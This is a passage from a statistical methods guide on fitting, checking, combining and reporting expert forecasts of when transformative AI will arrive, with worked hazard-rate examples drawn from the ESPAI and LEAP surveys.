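The fixed-probabilities answers imply a hazard that keeps rising, while the fixed-years answers imply one that peaks in the second decade. The two sets of intervals cover different years, so we compare them by assuming a constant rate within each interval. The fixed-probabilities answers then give 3.0% a year for the first decade, 3.9% for the second and 5.4% for the following twenty years. The hazard rises from the first decade to the second in both formats, and the shapes differ only after year 20, when the fixed-probabilities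 rate is about three times the fixed-years rate.

Because these medians come from different people, they can form a hazard curve that nobody believes. Suppose one person expects a constant hazard of 2% a year, another a constant 4%, and a third no chance for ten years and then 8% a year. Their median probabilities are 18% by year 10, 55% by year 20 and 80% by year 40. Those medians imply a hazard of 2% a year for the first ten years, 6% for the next ten and 4% for the last twenty. The implied hazard peaks in the middle period and then falls, although none of the three people expects it to fall.

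The medians also don't show how much respondents differ. Even without the earliest and latest 15% of answers, respondents' dates for a 10% chance of HLMI range from 2 to 20 years away. The average hazard rate up to that date is 5.3% a year for someone at the early end and 0.5% for someone at the late end. An analyst can use ESPAI's public data to calculate three rates for each respondent and count how many have a rising, falling or peaked hazard. That count would be more informative about the shape of expert opinion than any curve drawn through medians.

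### Fitting a smooth curve

Average rates are too coarse for some purposes. A planner may need the chance for 2031 when the respondent answered only for 2030 and 2035, and an analyst combining the two question formats needs a complete curve from each person. The usual solution is to choose a family of curves, defined by a formula with a few adjustable numbers, and set those numbers so that the curve passes close to the answers.

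ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so its curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Grace and colleagues therefore gave each respondent the gamma curve with the smallest total squared difference between its probabilities and the respondent's.

Adamczewski ranked these fits by quality. The typical fit was acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% the curve matched two answers well and was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but her fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. That error changes the odds from 9:1 to about 7,000:1 and raises her average hazard over the 150 years from 1.5% to 5.9% a year.

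The squared-error rule allows this because it counts a ten-point miss the same wherever it occurs. Adamczewski argues for log loss instead:

log loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the respondent's probability, q is the curve's, and the analyst adds up the result over her answers. Moving a 90% answer to 99.98% adds about as much squared error as moving a 50% answer to 60%, but it adds about 27 times as much log loss. In Adamczewski's refits, log loss stopped the curves from abandoning the end points.

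He goes further and recommends "flexible" curves, which pass exactly through all three answers. He developed them himself, and their details are proprietary, though the fitted curves are public. His general point does not depend on them. A family of curves constrains the respondent's beliefs, and nobody has given a reason why beliefs about AI should follow a gamma distribution.

Changing the loss function or the distribution family hardly moved the survey's aggregate cumulative curve. Adamczewski suggests that most individual fits were good enough for the bad ones to make little difference, but he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

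### How the family can decide the shape of the hazard

That reassuring result is about cumulative curves, but two cumulative curves that look alike on a chart can have quite different hazards. If a curve is at 90% at the start of a year, the hazard for that year is 5% if the curve ends the year at 90.5%, and 10% if it ends at 91%.

Choosing one of these families also rules out some hazard shapes before the analyst looks at the data. A gamma hazard can rise toward a limit, stay constant or fall toward a limit, but like a Weibull hazard, it can't rise and then fall. A lognormal curve, which treats the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed, always has a hazard that rises and then falls.

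Suppose a respondent gives the event a 10% chance of happening within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. Each family has exactly one curve through those two points.

| | Gamma | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Chance within 100 years | 89% | 91% | 80% |
| Hazard in year 10 | 1.5% a year | 1.4% a year | 1.8% a year |
| Hazard in year 20 | 1.9% a year | 1.8% a year | 2.0% a year |
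| Hazard in year 40 | 2.2% a year | 2.4% a year | 1.8% a year |
| Hazard in year 100 | 2.6% a year | 3.3% a year | 1.3% a year |

Up to year 40, the three cumulative curves stay within a few percentage points of one another, too close to distinguish with any survey. But the gamma and Weibull hazards are still rising in year 40, while the lognormal hazard has been falling since about year 20.

The two points in this example come from ESPAI's fixed-years medians. All three curves miss the remaining median, 30% within 20 years, which produced the peak in the average rates. The gamma family can't reproduce that peak, but it fits the rising hazard in the fixed-probabilities medians well. A gamma curve that reaches 50% after 20 years can reach 10% after 4.9 years and 90% after 53, almost exactly what respondents said.

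Flexible curves avoid this restriction at the answered points, but the hazard between those points still depends on the smoothing rule. A sensible precaution is to plot the average rates as steps and draw at least two fitted curves over them, including one from a family whose hazard can peak. If the hazard rises in one fit but not in another, the answers don't determine whether it is rising, and the report should describe only the steps.

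### "Never", 0% and 100%

An answer of "never" can't be plotted as a point on a curve. ESPAI's analysts coded it as a very distant year, and Grace and colleagues found that the choice of year made no difference to the results. But this coding can erase the respondent's doubt. Suppose someone gives 10% within 10 years, 50% within 40 and "never" for the 90% date. The best gamma fit by squared error goes through her first two answers, passes 90% soon after year 100 and reaches 99% by year 200, even though she said the probability would never reach 90%.

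A two-part question keeps that doubt in the curve. If this respondent gives an 80% chance that the event ever happens, her curve conditional on it happening must pass through 12.5% at year 10 and 62.5% at year 40. If that conditional curve is a Weibull, her overall hazard falls from 2.1% a year in year 40 to 0.5% in year 100. The Weibull curve in the table, which ignores her doubt, has the hazard rising from 2.4% to 3.3% over the same period.

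An answer of 100% leaves no survival probability, so the average rate up to that date is infinite and the hazard afterward is undefined. Such answers are common. More than a quarter of ESPAI's fixed-years respondents gave a 100% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073. Most of them probably meant "almost certain". If people round to the nearest percent, "100%" means at least 99.5%. For someone who gave 50% at 20 years and 100% at 50 years, the average rate between the two dates is then at least 15% a year. Similarly, 0% within ten years means a rate between zero and 0.05% a year. Reporting these answers as limits is more honest than replacing them with a number such as 1% or 99%.

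Analysts also need rules for typing errors. When respondents were asked for a number of years and entered something between 2000 and 3000, ESPAI's analysts assumed they meant a calendar year and subtracted the survey year. This is usually right, but it would turn a sincere answer of 2,500 years into 477. If the form displayed "you mean the year 2033" beside the box, analysts would not have to guess.

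### Checking one person's answers

Suppose that at the start of 2027 Clara, an invented respondent, forecasts when AI will be able to do every job that people can do remotely. She gives a 5% chance by the end of 2028, 20% by 2030, 15% by 2035 and 25% by 2050.

Clara's 15% by 2035 contradicts her 20% by 2030. About one respondent in thirteen made this mistake at least once in ESPAI's 2023 round, and the analysts had to discard those answers because they couldn't ask the respondents what they meant. Here the organizers can ask Clara, who explains that she gave the chance for each period separately, so her cumulative answers are 5%, 25%, 40% and 65%.

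She has also named the end of 2034 as her 50% date, which conflicts with her 40% chance by the end of 2035. She had pictured the leading company when naming a date and had thought about possible setbacks when giving probabilities. After weighing both considerations, she settles on 45% by the end of 2035 and a 50% date at the end of 2038. These answers agree well, since a constant rate between her answers for 2035 and 2050 would put the 50% date only about two months later than the one she named.

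The next check uses milestones that are part of the event. Clara gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to do every software engineering job that people do remotely. Her event includes those jobs, so the chance she gives for them can't be lower than the 25% she now gives for all remote work. She raises the 20% to 45%. This check works only when one event strictly includes the other. A respondent can consistently expect AI to prove new theorems before it can fold laundry, even though folding laundry seems easier.

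Finally, the organizers compare Clara's direct answers about the hazard with her totals. She said that in each year from 2031 to 2035 there would be a 10% chance of arrival if it had not happened before. Her survival probability at the end of 2030 is 75%, and five such years would reduce it to 0.75 × 0.9⁵ = 44%. That implies a 56% chance of arrival by 2035, but she had said 45%. A total of 45% requires a hazard of about 6% a year. Clara expects investment to slow after 2030, so she keeps the total and lowers the yearly figure.

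| By the end of | First answer | Revised answer | Average rate since the previous date, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 5% | 2.6% a year |
| 2030 | 20% | 25% | 11.8% a year |
| 2035 | 15% | 45% | 6.2% a year |
| 2050 | 25% | 65% | 3.0% a year |

Small mismatches aren't worth anyone's time, so the organizers need a way to decide which ones to raise. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against someone who offered those probabilities as prices. For two answers p and q to the same question, their measure works out as

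size of contradiction = −2 ln[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]

A score above 0.01, roughly what answers of 50% and 60% would produce, counts as a failure. Clara's 45% and 56% score 0.012. A respondent who gave 1% and 5% for the same early year would score 0.016, although her answers are only four points apart. This sensitivity to small gaps at low probabilities is useful for hazard curves, because in the early years a small difference in probability means a large difference in hazard.

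A curve can pass all of these checks and still make no sense. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to the time frame among the skills of superforecasters. In studies that Mellers ran on the fall of Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria, ordinary forecasters put the chance at 40% within three months, and others put it at 41% within six months. These answers pass the checks because the probability doesn't fall as the period gets longer. But together they imply that if the regime survived the first three months, its chance of falling in the next three was under 2%. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, which implies 11% for the second three months. Showing respondents the hazards that their answers imply might catch this kind of problem.

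### Letting the respondent resolve the contradiction

Software could have repaired Clara's answers without asking her, by moving them to the nearest set of consistent numbers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A forecaster says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the right figures were 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. But if they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the repair makes it wrong. We can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone, but we might be able to if we know the forecaster's reasons.

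Clara's first contradiction is a stronger example of the same point. Mechanically repairing her 20% and 15% would have given 17.5% for both 2030 and 2035, which implies a hazard of zero for the five years in between. But she thought arrival in those years was fairly likely.

The organizer should show her the conflicting answers in neutral terms, without suggesting which to change, and ask her to explain any revision. It is enough to say, "You gave 25% by 2030 for all remote jobs and 20% for software jobs alone. Would you like to change either?" If she wants to keep the contradiction, the organizer should record that too, because she may read the two questions as being about different events.

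Both the original and the revised answers are worth keeping, because revision removes information. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalyzed experiments in which people judged linked statements, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was one of the two. They found that consistency was a less useful guide to accuracy when the question format made it trivially easy to be consistent. A form that rejects falling probabilities produces cleaner curves, but researchers can then no longer see which respondents understood the question unaided.

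### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency matters even when nobody knows the right answer. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set would score better whatever happens. The theorem applies to proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses how far the theorem's conditions can be relaxed.

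The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% for arrival by 2030 and 20% for arrival by 2035, and the repaired version gives 25% for both.

| What happens | Total penalty for 30% and 20% | Total penalty for 25% and 25% |
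|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2030 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Arrival from 2031 to 2035 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| No arrival by 2035 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

The repaired version does better in all three cases, but only barely in two of them. The guarantee covers only the total, so one of the two answers can still get worse, as in the election example. It also doesn't show whether a naturally consistent person knows more about the subject.

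Older studies of doctors and economists found little or no link between how consistent people's probabilities were and how accurate they were. Collins and colleagues argue that some of these studies had too few participants to detect a link. They also point out that errors in opposite directions canceled out in the consistency score but added up in the accuracy score.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger test with 268 people, from poker novices to experts. Participants estimated how often, in 1,000 deals, three cards would show various patterns. The patterns in each group covered every possibility without overlap, so the estimates for each group should have added up to 1,000. Accurate estimates are automatically consistent, so measuring both on the same group would have artificially created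 a correlation. The researchers therefore compared each person's consistency on one group with their accuracy on another. Of the 90 correlations they calculated, 30 at each of three levels of experience, 68 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative.

Mellers and colleagues likewise found that superforecasters matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of consistent reasoning. But those tests used problems such as working out the chance of a disease from a medical test result, and card deals have known probabilities. Neither study involved a single event decades away. Collins and colleagues also found that consistency on one task predicted accuracy on another only to a limited extent. A consistent curve for HLMI therefore shouldn't be taken as a sign that the respondent knows when HLMI will arrive.

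AI forecasters allow larger experiments because researchers can ask them thousands of linked questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether models' forecasts moved in only one direction over time where logic required it. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule badly in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 16%. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of its models on two consistency tests, one of which checks that an outcome is rated at least as likely as any other outcome that implies it. The difference may be due partly to the models and partly to whether they saw the linked outcomes together. In Yuan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, GPT-5.1 still broke such rules when it answered each question separately.

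Paleka and colleagues compared models' results on ten kinds of consistency check with the models' forecasting accuracy. One check, that an event is never less likely than another event that implies it, is the rule behind "probabilities never fall with time". Its correlation with accuracy was modest, between 0.21 and 0.52 depending on the questions and the measure. Correlations were higher, from 0.69 to 0.92, for a check on conditional probabilities, which tests whether the chance of one thing, times the chance of a second given the first, equals the chance of both. Multiplying yearly survival chances to get a total applies the same rule, so the last of Clara's checks looks like the most informative. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers tested few models and stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting.

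Making a forecaster consistent is different from finding one who already is. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate. They note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the consistency checks.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning for a group of linked questions, then revise the probabilities together. On 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, this removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers removed all of the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. When they withheld the reasoning from the trained model,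 it improved the score by only 2.7%.

Some of the 9.3% may not come from consistency, because the training also rewarded the model for matching real outcomes. Simply averaging ten separate forecasts for each question gave a 6.6% improvement. Still, the sharp drop without the reasoning supports asking Clara why her answers differ before changing any of them.

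## Combining respondents and reporting the result

A panel of 40 people produces 40 curves, and most readers want one. Combining them usually distorts the median date very little, but it can distort the hazard curve a lot. Some ways of averaging make the combined hazard fall over time and others make it rise, even when every panel member thinks the hazard is constant.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

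Suppose half of a panel, the fast camp, gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, and the other half, the slow camp, gives it 1%. One way to combine their forecasts is to average the probabilities at a chosen date. By the end of year ten, the fast camp's cumulative probability is 89% and the slow camp's is 10%, so the panel's is 49%. The other way is to average the dates at which the camps reach a chosen probability. The fast camp reaches 50% after 3 years and the slow camp after 69, so the panel reaches it after 36, far later than the roughly ten years that averaging probabilities gives. On a chart with years along the bottom, the first method averages vertically and the second horizontally.

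Whether to average probabilities or dates depends on what the disagreement between forecasts means, according to Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a guide to combining infectious disease models. Averaging probabilities treats each forecast as a possible future and keeps the disagreement in the result. Averaging dates treats each forecast as a noisy reading of one underlying distribution, so high and low readings cancel. In their example, one model is centered on 100 cases of a disease and another on 120. Averaging the probabilities produces a curve with two humps, while averaging the case numbers produces a single hump at 110. People who disagree about AI timelines often have different theories of how AI will develop, which is a reason to average their probabilities, because a date halfway between two theories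 may be one that neither supports.

Averaging dates also fails in practice. In Adamczewski's tabulation of ESPAI's 2023 answers, the median 50% date for HLMI was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310 years away. For the 90% date, the mean was 457,000 years away. ESPAI's analysts counted "never" as 100 million years, and four such answers among the 875 people in that group would produce a mean of that size. If they had used a billion years instead, the mean would have been about ten times larger.

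Taking the median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve in both directions. A respondent's probability for 2040 is above 30% exactly when her 30% date falls before 2040, so a count of the people on each side comes out the same whether one counts probabilities or dates. (If the panel has an even number of members, the two can differ slightly, depending on how the analyst splits the middle pair.)

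### Mean, median or odds

ESPAI used the mean of probabilities. The main weakness of this rule is that it almost ignores differences between very small probabilities. Adamczewski compares forecasts of 1% and 10% with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair, but the mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root for n people:

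combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

This gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. The extra sensitivity is useful if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds for it. If she was overconfident or just typed a small number, the rule gives her far too much influence.

The rule fails when someone answers 0% or 100%. If a hundred people say 50% and one says 0%, the combined probability is 0%, and if one person says 0% and another says 100%, the combined probability is undefined. Adamczewski found that for nearly every year, many of the ESPAI respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. One can cap the extremes, for instance by replacing everything below 1% with 1%, but then the cap largely determines the result. When he capped answers at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean was close to the ordinary mean of probabilities. He considers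 that cap too severe, since the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

The method works well enough with a handful of forecasts that contain no zeros. Atkinson applied it to the timelines in Epoch AI's literature review and got a 50% date of 2043 for AGI, with 10% and 90% dates of 2024 and 2104. Another method of combining the same forecasts gave similar results.

Some studies have tested which rules produce accurate forecasts, but none involved an event decades away. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) analyzed 49 studies in which experts estimated uncertain quantities. Averaging the experts' distributions and taking the median of the result gave errors 29% smaller than averaging the experts' medians. Giving more weight to experts who had performed better made the reduction 58%. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of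 possible futures*, found that most of the methods they tested did better than a simple mean or median.

The first of these results supports averaging probabilities. The gains from weighting are harder to get in this field, because nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of transformative AI. A survey could weight respondents by their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year, but someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not be good at predicting the 2040s. Equal weights are a reasonable default, with the mean of the probabilities as the main curve and the median beside it as a check.

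### What moved the ESPAI curve

Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how much these choices can matter. He changed two important things at once, pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL and replacing the mean of probabilities with the median. (His flexible curves hardly mattered.)

We can roughly separate the two changes using the published dates. In the table below, the first row is the HLMI curve as first published, and the last row is his curve. The middle row is our own estimate, which averages the original HLMI and FAOL curves and assumes a constant hazard between their published points. The rates are also our estimates.

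| Curve | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date | Rate from 20% to 50% | Rate after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 2.9% a year | 1.5% a year |
| HLMI and FAOL, mean of probabilities | about 2036 | about 2075 | after 2110 | 1.2% a year | 1.0% a year |
| HLMI and FAOL, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 1.9% a year | 3.1% a year |

Pooling accounts for nearly all of the change in the 50% date. Switching to the median then moves the date by only a couple of years. This fits Adamczewski's remark that his method and the original give very similar median years for each question separately.

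The rule matters much more away from the middle of the distribution. The 20% date moved by 17 years, about 5 from pooling and 12 from using the median. Pooling alone would have made the 80% date later, since the original method put it in 2843 for FAOL, but using the median made it earlier.

The rates in the last two columns change even more. With the mean of probabilities, the hazard falls after the 50% date, whether or not the two questions are pooled. With the median, it rises by more than half. Two analysts could therefore start from the same answers, make no arithmetic mistakes, and reach opposite conclusions about whether experts expect the hazard to rise.

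The distribution of expert opinion helps explain the reversal. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near 100%. For later years, more respondents are in the high cluster. The mean rises steadily as they move, but the median stays low until about half have crossed, then climbs quickly through the sparsely populated gap, which looks like a burst of hazard. The effect is as extreme as it can be in the panel with two camps, where the median curve has a hazard of 20% a year forever if the fast camp has one extra member, and 1% if the slow camp does.

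Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one combines respondents' probabilities at each date or their dates at each probability, but he has very low confidence that it is better than the mean. His curve fairly describes the middle respondent at each date, but it doesn't justify concluding that the hazard rises over time.

### How averaging bends the hazard

The mean of probabilities has its own distortion, which always works in the same way. The panel's hazard in any year is an average of its members' hazards, but the weights change over time. With two camps, the formula is

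panel hazard = (w₁S₁h₁ + w₂S₂h₂) / (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂)

where w is a camp's share of the panel, S is the survival probability it gives for the start of the year and h is its hazard for that year. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) derives the same weighting for product lifetimes and other waiting times.

In year one both survival probabilities are 100%, so the panel's hazard is the simple average of 20% and 1%, or 10.5%. By the start of year ten, the fast camp gives only a 13% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, while the slow camp gives 91%. The slow camp therefore has about seven times the weight, and the panel's hazard is 3.4%. By year twenty it is 1.3%, a fall of nearly 90% from year one, even though no panel member expects the hazard to fall.

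The combined hazard falls whenever people with different constant hazards are averaged in this way, because those with higher hazards lose weight in the average faster. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that with two constant rates, the combined rate falls toward the slower one. This effect can make the combined hazard fall even when some respondents' own hazards are rising.

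Other rules bend the same two forecasts differently.

| Rule | Hazard in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 10.5% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Mean of dates | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The mean of dates keeps the hazard constant, because averaging two constant-hazard curves horizontally only stretches the time axis. But the resulting rate is close to the slow camp's, since the slow camp's dates are so much larger. The geometric mean of odds makes the hazard more than double over time. Depending on the method, the combined hazard curve can fall, stay flat or rise even when every panel member's hazard is constant, so its shape is weak evidence of what the members think.

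*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes an early engineering example of this problem. Frank Proschan examined the times between equipment failures on a fleet of aircraft. When he pooled the data from all the planes, the failure rate seemed to fall, as if the equipment improved with use. Taken separately, each plane's data fitted a constant rate, but the rate differed from plane to plane.

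Proschan could settle the question only because he had each plane's record. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) notes that survival figures for a whole group aren't enough to settle it. For a panel, the equivalent records are each respondent's answers, so anyone who has only the published average can't tell why its hazard falls.

### When the fall is a real inference

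Sometimes a planner should accept the fall in the hazard. A minister who has no view of her own and thinks each camp equally likely to be right is in the same position as the forecaster who was unsure whether the problem is easy or hard. If nine years pass without transformative AI, her confidence in the fast camp should fall from 50% to about 13%, and her hazard for year ten should be 3.4%.

This reasoning holds only if the camps represent rival hypotheses about the world and the planner accepts the weights given to them. The number of people in each camp is a poor guide to those weights. If the panel's organizers had recruited twice as many people from the fast camp, the starting hazard would have been 13.7% instead of 10.5%, with no new evidence about AI. Also, if the same argument convinced sixty people, their answers represent something closer to one hypothesis than to sixty.

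The fall in the combined hazard is an artifact when the curves differ because of the survey itself. With ESPAI's two question formats, the 50% points for HLMI were 17 and 34 years away. Even if every respondent's hazard were constant, averaging those two curves would make the combined hazard fall from 3.1% to 2.8% a year over thirty years. Failure to build HLMI by 2053 would not show that one of the question formats had been right, so a planner can learn nothing from that fall.

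Reporting the fall as something the panel expects is also wrong. If the organizers asked members directly for the chance of arrival in year ten, given that it hadn't happened earlier, half would say 20% and half 1%, for an average of 10.5%. The curve built from their cumulative probabilities gives 3.4%. Both figures are correct, but 10.5% is the average of what members would say, while 3.4% is what an outsider who started with equal trust in each camp should conclude. A report that includes a falling combined hazard should also give the number of respondents whose own hazard falls.

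### Disagreement, uncertainty and sampling error

A range of dates around a combined forecast can mean at least three things, and readers often mistake one for another. It can show how far apart the respondents are, how unsure each of them is, or how precisely the survey has measured the average.

The spread between forecasters' medians can be much narrower than each forecaster's own uncertainty. In August 2026, the three AI Futures Project forecasters had medians for an Automated Coder within 26 months of one another, but Lifland's own range from 10% to 90% covered 43 years. A reader who saw only the medians would have thought the date almost settled. The reverse can also happen, when panelists are each confident but disagree with one another.

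LEAP reports both. For questions about quantities, panelists usually give three percentiles, and the researchers fit a distribution to each person's answers and average them. They then divide the variance of the result:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The report's example is the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030.

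| Range for 2030 | From | To | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the averaged distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% | Uncertainty and disagreement together |
| Middle half of experts' medians | 9% | 30% | Disagreement |
| Median 25th and 75th percentile answers | 9% | 28% | A typical expert's own uncertainty |

The last two ranges are nearly the same for this question only by coincidence. The report points out that neither is a confidence interval. It also explains that by "the median expert gives a 25% chance" it means the median of the experts' 25th percentile answers, which need not be any one expert's answer.

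Researchers disagree about whether a combined forecast should include the disagreement among forecasters. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) argue in *Measuring Uncertainty of A Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* that it should. They say that for a policy maker with several expert forecasts, the uncertainty of the combination is that of a forecaster picked at random from the group. Howerton and colleagues, however, cite proofs that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters (those for whom events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time) gives a curve that is too wide, unless the forecasters all agree. This happens because each forecaster knows something the others don't, and averaging doesn't add their knowledge together. But if the forecasters are individually overconfident, the extra width can correct for it. Since people usually give ranges that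 are too narrow, keeping the disagreement seems the safer choice for transformative AI.

The third kind of range, the confidence interval of an average, is much narrower in a large survey. ESPAI's plots showed one calculated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents and recalculating the average curve. For example, 837 people gave a probability that HLMI would arrive within 20 years. If their answers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, the 95% interval for the mean would extend only two points either way, yet the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski worries that casual readers mistook the narrow band for the range of expert opinion. When he plotted the range containing 95% of individual curves, it covered almost the whole chart, so he recommends shading the middle half instead.

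### What to publish

A report should give at least two points on the cumulative curve. Adamczewski suggests 20% and 80%, which he summarizes in one sentence by saying that surveyed experts think full automation unlikely by 2048 but probable by 2103. In his shortest version, he says only that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between those years. This leaves out the 20% chance of an earlier date, which someone making urgent preparations most needs to know.

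The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, also written for a policy audience, reported that the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. If "best guess" means the 50% date, the average hazard rate between the two dates is 20% a year, but the rate can't be calculated if it means the single most likely year. A report should use the word "median" or give the percentage.

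The range of individual curves belongs next to the combined one. For Adamczewski's pooled curve, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A reader who saw only the median, 20% by 2048, would not know that a quarter of respondents put the probability above 60%.

Results for each question and format should also appear separately, but close together, because writers tend to repeat only one of them. Adamczewski found seven works that quoted a date from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the date for HLMI. That is a small sample, and it doesn't show why the writers chose that date.

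When respondents divide their probability among periods, analysts should not take the median for each period. Suppose three people divide 100% among "by 2035", "2036 to 2050" and "later". One answers 80, 10 and 10; another answers 10, 80 and 10; and the third answers 10, 10 and 80. The median for each period is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. LEAP used means for its scenario questions for this reason. Analysts can instead take the medians of the cumulative probabilities, here 10% by 2035 and 90% by 2050, and calculate the probability for each period from those.

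Finally, the report should give hazard rates by period and name the rule behind them. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, a compact version might read:

Averaging respondents' probabilities gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 50% date is 2040 among people who gave dates and 2057 among people who gave probabilities. The middle 70% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years between 4% and 75%. The combined hazard is 2.9% a year from 2031 to 2047 and 1.5% from 2047 to 2110. Disagreement between respondents may explain some or all of this fall.

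The definition and its conditions would go directly above it.

### Readers who want one number

Someone who asks a friend when AI will change the world may find all of this useless. Most people don't think in distributions, and a range can sound like a refusal to answer. Even three numbers may confuse more people than they help, but readers will at least understand a single year.

Readers tend to treat a median year as a deadline. If a forecaster announces a median of 2032, many people will hear a prediction that transformative AI will arrive in 2032. They will think the forecast has failed if it hasn't arrived by 2033, even though the forecaster gave that outcome an even chance. After a few such years, the public may stop listening to warnings that were reasonable.

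Giving both an early and a late date avoids this without statistical language. A listener who hears "It could happen before 2030, and it will probably happen before 2040" knows to prepare for both. People also handle ranges in other parts of life. For example, American universities publish the range of test scores for the middle half of their students, and applicants seem able to use it.

Another option is to report the result as a count of possible futures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's latest figures for AGI, experts give a 20% chance that a majority of the panel will not recognize it this century. After allowing for this, the figures translate roughly into ten equally likely futures. AGI arrives by 2039 in two of them, between 2040 and 2050 in two, between 2051 and 2065 in two, and later in the century in two. In the last two, it has not arrived by 2100. This takes no longer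 to say than an explanation of what a median is, and it shows readers why a single date is not enough.

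## Updating and scoring a curve before the event happens

A forecaster's dates can change because time has passed without transformative AI arriving, or because she has learned something about AI. Anyone can calculate the first kind of change from her old curve. The second kind reflects new information, so a revised forecast should report the two separately.

### What an empty year does to the forecast

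If the event has not happened by date T, the chance that it still has not happened by a later date t is

S(t | nothing by T) = S(t) / S(T)

Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance of arrival by the end of year five and 50% by the end of year twelve. After five years without arrival, her survival probability for year twelve is 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, so her chance of arrival by then has dropped from 50% to 37.5%. This drop follows from her original forecast and doesn't mean she has changed her mind. She started with a 20% chance that the event would arrive in the first five years, making her year-twelve probability 100%, and an 80% chance that it wouldn't, making it 37.5%. The weighted average is 0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 37.5% = 50%, which matches her original forecast for year twelve.

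If a year passes without transformative AI and a forecaster learns nothing else, her hazards for the remaining years don't change, because each one already assumed no earlier arrival. Comparing her old and new hazard curves is therefore the best way to see whether new information changed her forecast. If her hazard for 2035 rose from 6% to 9%, something other than the passage of time caused the increase. Her median date is a poor guide, because it moves later with every year in which the event could have arrived but didn't.

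How fast the median moves depends on the shape of the curve. Each forecast in this table starts with a median 12 years away.

| Hazard | Median wait at the start | After 5 years without arrival | After 10 years without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 5.6% a year | 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| Rising, Weibull with κ = 2 | 12 years | 8.0 years | 5.6 years |
| Falling, even odds of 12% or 2% a year | 12 years | 16.3 years | 21.4 years |

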